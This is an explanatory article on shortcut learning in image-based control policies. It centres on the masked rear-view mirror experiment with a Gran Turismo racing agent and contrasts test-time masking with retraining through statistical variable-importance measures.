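# Testing whether a visual control policy uses a cue: masking, retraining and shortcut learning

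## Policies that act from images, and the shortcuts they learn

A visual control policy is a learned function that turns camera images into actions, such as steering angles for a car, joint torques for a robot arm or button presses in a video game. Engineers train it on examples or by trial and error, and the training doesn't specify which parts of the image it will depend on. A policy can therefore do its task well while depending on something irrelevant to it, such as the colour of a tabletop or a number in the corner of a screen. A cue is any identifiable part or property of the input that could inform the action. To test whether a policy uses a particular cue, researchers hide the cue, either from an already trained policy or throughout the training of a new one, and compare the results.

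### Observation, action, policy and return

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, and Murphy (2024) defines them in general form in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, an agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state. The policy, π, maps what the agent has observed to an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the episode's total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1.

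*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that illustrates these terms. Its observation is a 64 by 64 pixel image from the front of the car (which, as an artifact of the simulator, includes the rear-view mirror), together with 17 numbers for velocity, acceleration, steering and the like. Ten times a second it outputs a change in steering angle of at most three degrees and a number that means throttle when positive and brake when negative. The reward, which is not calculated from the image, is the car's progress along the centre line of the track since the last step, minus penalties for leaving the course, touching walls and steering erratically.

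In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and collects rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Imitation learning does not require a reward. An expert, usually a person, performs the task, and the training data pair each observation with the expert's action. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the image. Imitation is more common than reinforcement learning in driving, according to the survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

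A policy that learns by imitation trains on pictures from the expert's driving, but at test time it receives pictures from its own. Guan and colleagues explain that once the policy departs from what the expert would have done, it can enter situations that are rare in the training data, and its errors compound. A difference between the training inputs and the inputs a policy now receives is called a distribution shift, and an imitating policy can cause one even when the road has not changed.

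### From pixels to commands

Engineers have traditionally split control from images into stages. A perception stage locates objects such as lane markings or a bottle, and a separate controller uses its output to choose actions. End-to-end training replaces these stages with one network and trains all of it together. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, did this for a PR2 robot, using a network of 92,000 parameters that maps a camera image and joint readings to motor torques. On tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle, joint training gave more consistent results than training vision and control separately.

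The reference point for driving is a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained a network on about 72 hours of human driving, with the driver's steering command as the only training signal. They mainly wanted to avoid having to recognise "specific human-designated features", such as lane markings and guard rails, or write rules about them. Although they never trained the network to detect the outline of a road, its early layers responded to that outline in a picture of an unpaved road.

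Nobody specifies which pixels an end-to-end policy should use, because the method is designed to make that unnecessary. In a follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the image regions that most influenced the steering. They found lane markings, road edges and other cars, but also roadside bushes, which an engineer probably wouldn't have thought to program. Bushes are a sensible guide to the edge of the road, but training doesn't distinguish them from any other pattern that happens to accompany the right steering angle.

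The meaning of "end-to-end" has since widened. Many current driving systems keep intermediate representations of the scene, and Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because their designers train those representations for the final driving behaviour. In the narrow sense, an end-to-end visual policy is a single network that maps pixels to control commands, with no hand-built perception stage. Such a network produces no list of detected objects that would show what it has taken from the image.

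Robotics now relies heavily on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a VLA as a vision-language network pretrained on web data and then trained further to output robot actions. Its input is one or more camera images, an instruction in words and usually the positions of the robot's joints. The further training, called fine-tuning, is most often imitation. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* that this training "supervises actions but not the visual evidence the policy uses". Their example is a robot that learns to pick up a mug. Its actions should depend on the mug, the robot and the distance between them, but a policy can also lower its training error by relying on background patterns that were present whenever the demonstrator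 succeeded.

### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did the most to establish the general idea of a shortcut and popularize the term. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The term covers several phenomena that researchers had already studied separately, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans effect". In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures of the same kind very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location.

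For robot policies, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, give a compact notation. T is the task that the instruction specifies. U is the visual information needed to carry it out, such as where the objects are. Z is a visual cue with no bearing on the task, and A is the action. The camera image contains both U and Z. The intended policy is

π(A | U, T),

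a distribution over actions given the relevant visual information and the task. The shortcut policy is

π(A | U, Z),

in which the cue has taken the place of the instruction. This can happen when T and Z are statistically dependent in the training data, so that seeing the cue gives away something about the task.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced a clear case with π0, a widely used VLA. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations that paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave it instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. The viewpoint was Z, and it had displaced T. Because U is still in the shortcut formula, the robot can locate and handle objects well while doing the wrong task.

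Many policies have only one task and no instruction, so T is constant and an irrelevant cue can only stand in for part of U. The definition in Xing and colleagues still applies, since it calls any reliance on task-irrelevant factors shortcut learning. It is a little broader than the definition in Geirhos and colleagues, where a shortcut has to fail somewhere. If a policy relies on an irrelevant cue whose correlation with the right action never breaks, it meets Xing and colleagues' definition even though the cue never causes it to fail. Under the narrower definition, which is more practical, a shortcut is a rule that works in training because a cue is correlated with the right action there, and that fails when the correlation is broken.

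The data also don't determine which cues are irrelevant. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The roadside bushes, for example, are decent evidence about the edge of the carriageway on a country road, but relying on them could be worthless in a city. Shortcuts can also come from outside the image. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three that researchers have found in learned driving planners: copying the expert's previous action, relying on the car's own status (such as its speed), and depending on the target point that marks where the route leads.

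### Visible, informative, used, needed

An example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, helps to separate four claims that people often run together. Two networks of identical design learn to drive by imitation. Model A receives a picture of the windshield and the dashboard. Model B receives the same picture with the dashboard masked out. On the dashboard is a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both models fit the demonstrations closely. On the road model B drives well and model A does not, because model A has learned to brake only when the light is already on. About the light one can say four different things:

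- It is visible. The light is in the image, at a resolution that survives whatever shrinking the image undergoes before it reaches the network. Anyone can check this by looking at the actual input.
- It is informative. In the demonstrations, knowing whether the light is on helps to predict whether the driver is braking. This is a fact about the data and would be true if nobody had trained a network at all.
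- This policy uses it. If the light changed and everything else in the picture stayed the same, the policy's braking would change. This is a fact about one trained network, and a second network trained on the same pictures might differ.
- Good performance needs it. Without the light, no policy that the same training could produce would drive as well. Model B refutes this.

For model A, the first three claims are true and the fourth is false. A policy can also fail to use a cue it needs. Model A's braking should depend on the pedestrian ahead, but it does not.

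The inference from "informative" to "used" is especially doubtful, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its actions. Gerigk and colleagues could still decode the task from the image features of policies whose actions had stopped following the visual cue. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) draws a similar distinction for driving VLAs. When a model's planned path hardly responds to the camera images, the visual evidence may be missing from its internal representation, or it may be present but unconnected to the action, and these two faults can't be told apart from the car's behavior alone.

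### Why a high score does not settle it

A score measures how well a policy acted under the test conditions. If the cue accompanies the right action in the test as it did in training, the intended policy and the shortcut policy choose the same actions and get the same score. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons, which a network could tell apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. More test pictures of the same kind cannot show which of the three rules the network has learned.

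The worse policy can even score higher on held-out demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues trained imitators to play the Atari game Pong, some on the ordinary screen and some on a screen that also displayed the previous action as a symbol. The imitators that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when they played. The same paper reproduces driving results by Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

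Measuring the return with the policy in control is therefore a better test than measuring prediction error. It would immediately reveal that model A relies on the brake light, because model A has to brake before the light can come on. It is much less effective at revealing reliance on a cue that the policy's own actions do not affect. A camera that is always in the same place, or a wall that is always behind the same object, stays correlated with the right action however the policy behaves. In reinforcement learning too, a policy can earn a high return in a training environment that never varies whether or not it relies on such a cue.

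*Driving on Memory* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a planner with no perception reached competitive scores on a driving benchmark using only the car's status, navigation command and past path. A good score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a planner uses its cameras. A later benchmark, NAVSIM, leaves out scenes that a car could pass by holding its velocity constant. Its developers interpret their results as showing that planners given only the car's status no longer compete with planners that use sensors.

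Shortcuts become a practical problem when the scene changes. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned several models on simulated tasks, then scattered three to five unrelated objects on the table. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 0.94 to 0.61 on a stacking task, and that of a smaller model, SmolVLA, fell from 0.75 to 0.18 on a kitchen task. Shortcuts may not explain all of the loss, because unfamiliar objects can also disturb a policy that never relied on the background, or physically obstruct the robot. But when the researchers added a training signal that steered π0.5's attention towards the relevant objects, its success rate in the cluttered stacking scene rose to 0.88, so reliance on the wrong cues probably explains a good part of the loss.

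Shortcuts also give people false beliefs about what an agent has learned. People tend to assume that a system which performs like a human does so in the human way, which Geirhos and colleagues call the "same strategy assumption". They describe rats that used the smell of paint to run a maze. The rats had seemed to be telling subtle colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. People can easily make the same mistake about driving policies, by assuming that a car which avoids collisions in simulation anticipates the movements of the traffic around it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the internal signals of policies that drove well by the usual scores, and found that in near-collisions they often failed to predict in time where the surrounding vehicles would go.

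## The rear-view mirror test in Gran Turismo 7

Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing game for the PlayStation. When Vasco and colleagues trained their agent in it, they switched off the on-screen displays, but the rear-view mirror remained as a notch at the top edge of the picture. The agent drove time trials with no other cars on the track, so the mirror showed only the road the car had just driven. The researchers nevertheless found signs that the agent was attending to the mirror, and they tested whether an agent could race as well without it.

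### The agent and its training

The agent comes from Sony AI, whose earlier agent, GT Sophy, beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players, as Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. GT Sophy received a map of the track edges and the exact positions of other cars directly from the game instead of using a camera. A real car could obtain this information only with outside equipment. Vasco and colleagues wanted a policy that needed only a front view and on-board measurements such as velocity.

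They trained two networks together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions from the image and the on-board measurements. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the learning algorithm uses those estimates to improve the actor. The critic also received the on-board measurements, but instead of the image it received the shape of the course ahead, given as 59 points along each edge and along the centre line, covering the next six seconds of driving at the current speed. The finished agent races without the critic. Because the critic never receives an image, blacking out part of the picture for the mirror test changes only the actor's input.

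The researchers trained the agent five times on each of three tracks, took the fastest policy from each run and had it drive 100 laps. At Monza, 94.0% of those 500 laps beat the best time among more than 138,000 human players. The share of laps that beat the best human time was 99.8% on a Tokyo expressway course and 100% at Spa. The agent's lap times were comparable to GT Sophy's.

Vasco and colleagues then retrained the agent at Monza, removing or changing one component at a time (ablation). Without images, the agent could not drive, even though it still had its velocity, acceleration and recent steering. It was slower without the velocity readings, without colour in the image, or with the image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Performance also fell when the critic received images instead of the course shape, and one of those runs failed to learn anything useful. Limiting the critic to the next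 two seconds of course made results unreliable, though four seconds worked slightly better than six.

The no-image result shows that the policy needs the image, but not which parts of it matter. The researchers used a heat map to try to identify those parts.

### From the heat map to the masked mirror

A heat map of this kind marks the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive. Vasco and colleagues adapted a method called Guided Grad-CAM, which was designed for image classifiers, and applied it mainly to the steering output. Let a be the steering change that the policy currently favours, and let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map in the last convolutional layer, which is a small grid recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method first gives each feature map a weight,

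wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂a/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

the average effect on steering of a small increase in one of the map's Z cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

M = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

Each feature map in this network has only four by four cells, so M is coarse. A last step adds fine detail by multiplying M by the gradient of a with respect to each pixel, again without the negative values.

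On long straights the resulting pictures highlighted distant features such as the horizon and the tree line, and in chicanes and tight bends they highlighted the nearby kerbs. The researchers compare this to the gaze of human racing drivers, who look far ahead on a straight and at the inside of the bend in a corner. The pictures also highlighted the rear-view mirror, though a driver alone on the track has no obvious reason to look at it.

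Vasco and colleagues guessed that the agent was using the mirror to work out where on the track it was. This is reasonable because the circuit never changes, so a particular rear view always occurs at the same place and the same bend always follows, whereas on an unfamiliar road the rear view would give little indication of the next bend. The actor also had no memory beyond its last few steering inputs, and training episodes began at random points around the track, so it could only infer its location from the current image, perhaps helped by the car's current speed.

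To test whether the mirror was essential, the researchers covered it with black pixels and trained new agents at Monza. As before, they did five training runs and evaluated 100 laps from the fastest policy of each. The agents trained without the mirror still consistently produced super-human laps. The researchers plotted the lap-time distributions but published no percentage to compare with the 94.0%. They concluded that the attention to the mirror was an "artifact" of training the agent end to end on a circuit that never changed.

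### What the masked agents show

The experiment gives good evidence that an agent can reach super-human speed at Monza without the mirror. Finding no difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one, and lap times in the same set-up did change when the agent lost velocity, colour or resolution. Super-human speed at Monza is also a demanding threshold. In a separate test, the game ran in real time instead of pausing while the agent chose each action, and that delay alone cut the share of laps that beat the human record from 94.0% to 69.3%. If masking the mirror had seriously harmed the agent's driving, the experiment would probably have shown it, but it might have missed a loss of a few hundredths of a second. How much five training runs can rule out is a separate statistical question.

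The result may also depend on the critic, which received precise information about the course ahead whether or not the actor could see the mirror, so masking the mirror did not make its estimates worse. Training with a weaker critic might have left the actor more dependent on every part of the image. Vasco and colleagues did not test the mask with a critic that learns from images.

The experiment tests whether agents need the mirror to race well, but it does not show whether the original agents used it. The masked agents are different networks, trained without the mirror. They could have learned to get the same information from the tree line while the original agents got some of it from the mirror, and both would then have raced equally well.

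The paper does not test the original agents with the mirror blacked out and no further training, which would show whether they used it. The closest test is in a study of robustness, where Vasco and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen pixels in the images given to trained Monza agents. The agents still completed laps with 10% of the pixels missing, but none did with 20% missing. When the researchers instead blacked out the pixels that the heat map highlighted, at most 5% of the image, performance dropped sharply. The highlighted pixels evidently mattered to the driving, but they included kerbs and horizon as well as any highlighted part of the mirror, so the test does not show how much of the drop came from masking the mirror. Together with the heat map, this result makes it somewhat more likely than not that the original agents made some use of the mirror.

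The word "artifact" is ambiguous. It could mean that the mirror lit up on the heat map without affecting the driving, or that the agents did use the mirror, but only because of the conditions in which they had trained. The paper's explanation, that the agent uses the mirror to localize itself, fits the second meaning, but the experiment is compatible with both.

The least tested part of the conclusion is that the static layout caused the attention to the mirror. The original and masked agents both trained on one unchanging circuit. If the layout was the cause, agents trained on many circuits should pay less attention to the mirror, but the study included no such agents. The lap times also fit other explanations. For instance, the mirror shows the edges of the road behind the car, which indicate how far left or right the car is and whether it is pointing along the track. That would be useful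 even on an unfamiliar circuit. Retraining at Monza without the mirror can't separate this explanation from localization, because the front view also contains road edges.

The masked agents also don't show that localization was unimportant, because the mask removed only one possible landmark. If the trees, the skyline or the kerbs provide the same information about the car's position, the mirror is redundant, and agents without it could have memorized the circuit just as thoroughly. Some of the other robustness results hint at such memorization. When the researchers changed the time of day, which alters the light and the clouds but not the road, the trained agents could not complete a lap. A policy that had learned to recognise Monza by its appearance at one hour would fail in this way, but so would a policy that could not find the road edge in unfamiliar light. The result is therefore suggestive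 at best.

If the image-based agents did localize themselves by landmarks, they probably did so only roughly. In the same paper, the agent often took a different line from GT Sophy on long straights, and it lost time to GT Sophy mostly in bends. Vasco and colleagues attribute this to GT Sophy's information about the distant track, which their own agent lacked. An agent that knew exactly where it was on a circuit it had memorized would not need that information.

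### From solo laps to traffic

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), from the same group, extended the camera-based agent to races against other cars. They masked the mirror from the start to imitate a single front-facing camera, citing Vasco and colleagues' finding that it "was not critical for race car control".

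Lee and colleagues' agent started last in four-lap races against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in controller. It consistently finished first on all three tracks. At Tokyo, its winning margins were larger than those of a human world champion and a version of GT Sophy trained for the comparison. Unlike the time-trial agent, it had a recurrent memory, which carries information from one frame to the next. Without the memory, it could not overtake any cars.

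The earlier null result may not hold in such races. In a time trial, the front view may well contain everything the mirror shows about the car's position, but in a race only the mirror shows a car approaching from behind. The reward in the new set-up also depended on such cars. It counted every opponent from 20 metres behind the agent to 40 metres ahead, and the agent lost reward whenever one of them gained ground on it. During training, the critic received the positions of up to seven cars within 20 metres behind the agent. The actor, which chose the actions, had only the front view and its memory of what had appeared there.

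Against good drivers, a racing policy often needs to account for the car behind. GT Sophy received separate lists of nearby cars in front and to the rear. Wurman and colleagues observed it blocking opponents and disrupting the slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance that helps a following car catch up. They also report that it sometimes overtook too early on straights, which left the opponent enough room to use the slipstream and pass it back.

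The races in Lee and colleagues' evaluation gave the agent little need to track cars behind it. The agent started last, so at first there were none, and later the cars behind it were mostly ones it had just overtaken and so had already seen. The built-in drivers were also slow enough for the agent to pass all 19 in four laps, so few of them would probably have threatened it from behind. Training was more varied, with random starting points and opponents whose engine power and weight differed by up to 25% from the standard car, but the published results come from races in which a missing mirror would affect performance relatively little.

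Those results show that an agent can win this kind of race without a mirror, but not whether it would have done better with one, since none of the ablations restored the mirror. At the Sarthe circuit, GT Sophy spent less time in contact with other cars than the camera-based agent did, which Lee and colleagues attribute to GT Sophy's precise perception of its surroundings. Some of that advantage could come from information about cars behind it, but the two agents differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate that effect. A direct test would train one set of agents with the mirror and another without, then race both from the front of the grid against faster opponents.

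### Attempts to reduce reliance on the layout

Lee and colleagues added two countermeasures because an agent might overfit to a fixed track. Early in training, most of an agent's experience comes from simple driving, and the network can rely too heavily on static features such as the track layout. They therefore reset the networks after 2,000 epochs, once the store of recorded experience was full, so that learning restarted from more varied data. They also randomly shifted each training image by up to four pixels to discourage reliance on exact visual details.

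In ablations at Tokyo, with three training runs per condition, the image shifts made results less variable from race to race, and the reset improved both stability and final performance. The ablations measured finishing place on the same track, so they show that the countermeasures helped the agent to race, but not whether they made it less dependent on the layout. They may not have reduced that dependence much, because a tree line shifted by four pixels is still recognisable and the reset network went on training at the same circuit. The researchers' heat maps, made by a different gradient method, still highlighted tree lines and skylines on straights. Lee and colleagues describe these features as aids to localization and as more stable cues than lane markings, which other cars can hide.

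Each agent in that study raced one type of car in fixed weather, and the authors leave generalization across tracks to future work. Vasco and colleagues had also named training on various tracks as a next step. Later research from the group varied the cars instead. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained on about 400 of the game's cars and tested on roughly 100 unusual ones held back from training. On the Grand Valley track, the method completed laps with 98% of the unfamiliar cars. The policies take lists of numbers rather than camera images, so their input includes no mirror. The experiments vary the car, its power and its mass, but treat the track as a fixed setting.

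Sony AI's retrospective *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (July 2026) still presents the agent of Lee and colleagues as the group's result in camera-based racing and describes no successor. None of these works reports the experiment that would test the static-layout explanation, which is to train agents with the mirror visible on many circuits and check whether they still depend on it.

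## Deciding what to ask: does this policy use the cue, or does training need it?

Vasco and colleagues retrained agents without the rear-view mirror. A different experiment is to black out the mirror for agents that trained with it. This tests whether a particular trained policy uses the mirror, while retraining tests whether the training procedure needs it. The two experiments can give different answers even when both cover the mirror with the same black rectangle. Statisticians have long drawn this distinction in their work on variable importance, and their definitions can be applied to visual policies with some care.

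### Two losses from one mask

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π that trained on full images and receives full images in the test. Let m be the mask, a function that takes an image and returns the same image with the cue covered. Feeding masked images to the trained policy gives the combination π∘m, which applies the mask and then acts as π would. The loss from test-time masking is

J(π) − J(π∘m).

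Now let π_m be a policy that trains on masked images from the start and also receives them in the test. The loss from mask-and-retrain is

J(π) − J(π_m).

Both terms of the test-time formula use the same network, so the loss describes that network. In mask-and-retrain, π and π_m are different networks that share only a training procedure.

The first loss minus the second is J(π_m) − J(π∘m), the performance recovered by letting a policy adapt to the missing cue. With ideal training this difference is never negative, because π∘m already acts on masked images and ideal training would find a policy at least as good. A small test-time loss is therefore a reason to expect a small retraining loss, but when the test-time loss is large, the retraining loss could be anywhere from zero to the same size.

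Both formulas measure return, but a cue can affect a policy's actions without affecting its return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that follows road signs. It turns right at the first junction because the sign points right, but turning left would have led to the destination by an equally long route. Masking the sign could change the turn without changing the distance travelled. Researchers therefore have to compare a policy's actions with and without the cue to find out whether they depend on it. The loss in return shows whether the dependence matters for performance.

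Researchers also have to measure J(π∘m) by running the masked policy. Estimating the return with a value function, such as the critic in an actor-critic agent, would take less computation, but that estimate is for the original policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three authors, makes this point. In one of its examples, the predicted return is 8.5 when part of the state is hidden, but the actual return is 8 whatever the agent observes, because the optimal policy goes north in every state.

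### Reliance of a model, of a class of models and of an algorithm

The standard definitions come from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Suppose a model f predicts an outcome Y from a cue X₁ and the remaining inputs X₂. Its original error, e_orig(f), is its expected loss on ordinary data. Its switched error, e_switch(f), is its expected loss when X₁ comes from a different, independent observation while Y and X₂ stay as they were. The switched cue still has a normal value, but it carries no information about the outcome. Model reliance is the ratio

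MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

A value of 2 means the error doubles when the cue becomes uninformative, and a value of 1 means the policy does not rely on the cue. Reliance can also be defined as the difference e_switch(f) − e_orig(f), which is the only usable definition when the original error is zero.

The test-time loss J(π) − J(π∘m) is an imperfect counterpart of that difference for a policy. A black rectangle is a single fixed value, unlike a mirror image from another moment, and it can disturb a policy just because it is unfamiliar. Fisher and colleagues also assume independent observations, but a policy's actions affect what it sees next. One bad steering command can worsen the rest of a lap, or the policy can correct it a moment later.

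A single model may also be unrepresentative, because many models can fit the same data about equally well while depending on different inputs. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues fix a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε, and collect all the models that do nearly as well as the reference:

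R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}.

Model class reliance is the range of model reliance over this set, from min MR(f) to max MR(f). If the maximum is low, no good model in the class depends much on the cue, and if the minimum is high, every good model depends on it.

Mask-and-retrain measures what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. It runs the same fitting algorithm twice, with and without X₁, and compares the losses of the two resulting models. Fisher and colleagues point out that this does not measure how much either model relies on X₁.

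Mask-and-retrain can, however, show the minimum reliance on the cue within the class. If π_m performs as well as π, then a good policy exists that ignores the cue completely, so the minimum is zero. The maximum remains unknown. For example, the masked agents at Monza don't rule out other, equally fast agents that depend heavily on the mirror.

Fisher and colleagues could compute the whole range for some simpler classes, such as linear models, but described the problem as open for neural networks. A rough substitute is to train several policies from different random seeds and mask the cue in each. Every good policy's reliance lies within the range, so the range is at least as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest values found among the good policies.

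Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the Rashomon effect in policies. They trained 100 networks, from different seeds, to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. A formal verification tool computed every state that each network could reach and showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed five jobs. The researchers then ranked the ten inputs by how sensitive each network's output was to them, and the rankings differed between networks.

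When the researchers required more than five jobs, five of these policies stopped behaving alike. With seven jobs, one always succeeded, another succeeded 94% of the time, a third 18%, and two never did. The experiment shows that policies that behave identically in one setting can behave very differently in another. It is weaker evidence about reliance on particular cues, because the same five inputs are at the top of every published ranking and the researchers did not trace any failure to a particular input.

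The range can also be unstable when data are scarce. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times and recomputed model class reliance each time, on a scale where 0 means no reliance. For one variable, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some good models did not rely on it, but 0.33 to 0.36 in another, suggesting that every good model did.

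### A worked example with two inputs

A policy with two inputs is enough to separate these quantities. Let the right action be a number s with mean 0 and variance 1. The policy receives two inputs, x₁ = s and x₂ = s, and its action is

a = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂.

J is the negative of the expected squared error between a and s, so a higher J means better performance. The variable x₂ represents the mirror, and x₁ represents the rest of the image.

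Every value of α gives an error of 0, so the training data cannot determine how much the policy depends on x₂. That depends on the details of training. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, it ends at α = 0.5, because the two inputs are identical and their weights receive the same updates. If the starting weights are unequal, it ends at a different α.

When α = 0.5, setting x₂ to zero makes the action 0.5s, and the error is the variance of the missing 0.5s, which is 0.5² = 0.25. Retraining without x₂ gives the policy a = x₁, which has an error of 0. The original policy therefore uses x₂, although the training procedure doesn't require it.

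Now suppose that a new layout breaks the link between x₂ and the task, so that x₂ is independent of s but still has mean 0 and variance 1. The original policy's error becomes the variance of 0.5s − 0.5x₂, which is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Retraining in the old layout did not reveal this problem. Masking did, but it underestimated the error, because a misleading cue adds more error than a missing one. The policy retrained without x₂ still has an error of 0 in the new layout.

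The 0.5 is also the policy's model reliance in its difference form, because switching x₂ with a value from another observation has the same effect as the new layout. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) derive a formula for linear models under squared error. Here it gives 2(1 − α)², which rises from 0 to 2 as α falls from 1 to 0. All these policies are perfect in the original layout, so model class reliance over them is the range from 0 to 2, while algorithm reliance is 0.

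A small change makes x₂ necessary. Let x₁ = s + n, where n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the policy use only the clean input, a = x₂. Setting x₂ to zero makes the action zero and the error 1.0. Without x₂, the best linear policy is a = 0.5x₁, because half the variance of x₁ is noise, and its error is 0.5. Retraining therefore recovers half of the test-time loss, and the other half remains because x₁ cannot replace all the information in x₂.

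| Case | Error with x₂ | Error with x₂ set to zero | Error after retraining without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ identical, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁ noisy, policy uses only x₂ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

### True to the model or true to the data

Statisticians have disagreed about how to define a variable's importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examined this disagreement in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by hiding different combinations of them. The hidden inputs must be replaced with other values. The interventional method draws these values without regard to the visible inputs, while the observational method draws values that normally occur with the visible inputs.

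The choice between an interventional and an observational method can decide whether an input counts as important. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without giving it body mass index. The interventional method assigned body mass index no importance, but the observational method assigned it some because it is correlated with inputs the model uses.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose. In their first case, hypothetical loan applicants tried to lower the default risk that a model assigned them by changing the features ranked most important. Interventional rankings, which are "true to the model", helped the applicants much more, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on its output. The second case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients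 and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational rankings, which are "true to the data", recovered more of the 40, so they better suit a biologist who wants to know about the genes rather than one fitted model.

Someone about to deploy a particular driving policy is like the loan applicant and should test that policy. An engineer deciding whether a car needs a rear-facing camera is more like the biologist, so masking and retraining is the more relevant experiment.

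A test that stays true to the data can miss shortcuts. In the example with two identical inputs, the observational method replaces x₂ with a value that fits x₁. That value is always s, so the error stays at 0 even though half of the action comes from x₂. Similarly, on a circuit that never changes, the front view nearly determines what the mirror shows, so filling in a matching mirror image would restore the cue and the test would miss any reliance on it.

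The observational method is closely related to retraining. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), if a model is optimal under squared error, averaging its predictions over the likely values of a hidden input gives the same result as an optimal refit without that input. In the noisy example, if s and n are normally distributed, averaging a = x₂ over the values of x₂ that could accompany a given x₁ gives 0.5x₁, the same as the retrained policy.

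Beechey and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging for explaining how reinforcement-learning policies behave, and they object to both simpler tests. A newly trained policy solves a different optimisation problem, so it may not behave as the original would with a feature missing. A policy that never trained with a fixed placeholder, such as a black patch, has not learned to treat it as missing information. These are good objections to treating either test as a full explanation of behaviour. They matter less when researchers want to find out whether performance depends on the cue, provided they check how the placeholder itself affects the policy.

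Statisticians usually call the retraining approach leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) defines it through the excess error on a new observation,

Δⱼ = |Y − f₍₋ⱼ₎(X)| − |Y − f(X)|,

where f₍₋ⱼ₎ is the model refitted without input j. In one simulation, the outcome depended on 5 of 500 variables, and the researchers had 200 observations. The fitted model used 17 variables, comprising the 5 relevant ones and 12 irrelevant ones. Leaving out any of the 5 clearly increased the error, while the estimates for the other 12 hovered around zero. The model was using 12 inputs that it did not need.

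An informative input can have a LOCO score near zero because, as Donnelly and colleagues note, the refitted model may do just as well if a correlated variable remains. The reverse experiment, which *xplainfi* (2026) calls leave-one-covariate-in, compares a model trained on one input alone with a model that has no inputs. In the example with identical inputs, x₂ passes this test perfectly, although leaving it out does not increase the model's error.

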